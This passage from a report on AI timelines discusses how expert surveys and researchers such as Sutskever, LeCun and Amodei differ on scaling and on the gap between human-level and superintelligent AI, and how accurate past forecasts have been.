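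Metaculus' criteria also differ from the levels in the engineer question. Its "weak AGI" is a single system that can pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person), answer 90% of a set of common-sense language puzzles, match the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics and learn to explore the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Its "superintelligent AI" can do anything people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them, directly or by designing other systems that can. The gap therefore starts with a system that might be useless as an engineer and ends with one that equals the best person in every field, by which point it would already be far ahead in many of them. Forecasters can also assume any method, including AI that improves itself, so the three-year forecast is not a separate estimate for scaling.

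### Why leading researchers disagree about scaling

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that he doubted another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what AI can do, because models generalise far worse than people. He compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and said that a student who did almost as well after 100 hours would probably have the better career. He called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said that the field was returning to an age of research, this time with much bigger computers.

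Sutskever doubts that today's methods will reach human level, but he expects superhuman AI soon after some system does. He estimated that a system able to learn as well as a person was five to twenty years away. Copies of it could learn different jobs throughout the economy and pool what they had learned, which he thought could amount to superintelligence even if the system never redesigned itself.

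Yann LeCun, who left Meta around the end of 2025 to found his own company, has a more basic objection to language models. He often points out that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes of visual data, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large model. He concludes that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world, and he wants to build systems that learn to predict what happens in it. In a March 2025 podcast, he said that a language model with enough training might feel like having an expert beside you, but would be retrieving answers rather than inventing solutions to new problems.

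Counting bytes exaggerates the difference, since one moment of vision is much like the next, and people born blind reason as well as anyone. LeCun's claim about new problems has also become less plausible in mathematics, where GPT-6 Astra has settled five Erdős problems that were unsolved when Epoch AI's test was assembled. This took RL, tools and a proof checker as well as a language model, but those are all known techniques, so their use does not support scepticism about scaling in the wider sense. His objection remains stronger for work that depends on the physical world, such as designing a bridge.

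Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects continued returns from scaling. He told Patel in February 2026 that he still held his 2017 view that clever new methods matter less than the amount of compute, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training and a training objective that still works at larger scale. He said RL now shows steady gains like those pretraining showed earlier. He expects RL on a wide variety of tasks to produce general skill, much as training on a wide variety of web pages did for early language models.

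Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and later co-founded Anthropic, said in a 2025 talk that when a scaling trend seems to break, he first suspects a mistake in the training. His own study supports this attitude, since its training schedule was badly chosen. However, someone who always suspects a mistake could be slow to recognise a real limit.

Much of this disagreement is about whether skills learned on automatically graded tasks carry over to other tasks. If Amodei is right, an AI engineer that practises on millions of testable programs should also get better at deciding what to build. If Sutskever is right, it will become extremely good at passing tests but improve much less at the rest of the job. Kirgis and colleagues' research agents were good at engineering but poor at choosing experiments, which fits Sutskever's description, though there were only a handful of runs.

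All four men also have money and reputation at stake. Amodei and Kaplan run a company built on scaling, while Sutskever and LeCun have raised funds for alternatives to it. Narayanan, an academic, is also unconvinced that AI will simply replace skilled people. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he expects it to amplify their abilities.

### Who answers and how the question is put

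Small changes in wording can move experts' answers by decades. AI Impacts asked some respondents when HLMI, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, would arrive, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. Such machines should be able to do every occupation too, so the dates should be close. In 2023, the forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation only by 2116. In the fourth edition, according to Portfolio, the years were 2042 and 2098. AI Impacts has not asked the question about vastly better machines in two equivalent forms, so nobody knows whether a similar change in wording would shift its medians.

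Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that turning each person's answers into a forecast curve, and then combining the curves, involves several judgement calls. These affect the forecast dates but not the 10% and 60% figures for the gap, which are simple medians of the respondents' answers.

Even a careful survey is easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its LEAP expert panel what share of the panel would later say that a scenario of rapid progress best matched the state of AI in 2030. The average answer was 23%. The institute first presented this as the probability of rapid progress and later corrected it, according to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate would still have answered 25% if they expected a quarter of the panel to choose the rapid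 scenario.

Survey results also depend on who responds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. But AI Impacts' sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on. The survey's response rate had fallen to 10% by the fourth edition. In 2023, researchers with over 1,000 citations were about 69% as likely to take part as researchers in general. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end, so dropping out was not a serious problem.

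The shortage of company researchers in surveys could greatly affect the results. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than those at AI companies. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed Anthropic staff and American adults for *The AI expectations gap*, which Anthropic published. They found that 91% of the staff but only 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030. Anthropic's staff see new systems before anyone else, but they also chose to work there, and many would profit if they were right.

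Most experts outside the companies expect less than company leaders do. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), report that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of those leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. They also found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A single median therefore leaves out much of the disagreement and the uncertainty.

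### How accurate experts have been

Experts have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

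The AI Impacts surveys show the same tendency. The forecast year for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2061 in the 2016 edition to 2059, 2047 and then 2042. Good forecasters' revisions should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier. Three consecutive revisions towards earlier dates, two of them large, suggest that respondents were slow to respond to the evidence.

Between 2016 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 14 years closer, but the researchers' median estimate of the chance of vastly better machines within two years of HLMI stayed at 10%. They may have had no new evidence about what follows HLMI, since nobody had a human-level system to scale up. Or 10% may be the number people write down when they think something is possible but can't estimate how likely it is.

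Experts have underestimated AI progress on benchmarks, but this is weak evidence that the gap will also be shorter than they think, because benchmarks are the kind of task that AI developers can most easily train for. Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists overestimated AI progress. Even an expert who underestimates the next test score can overestimate how much of a job the test covers.
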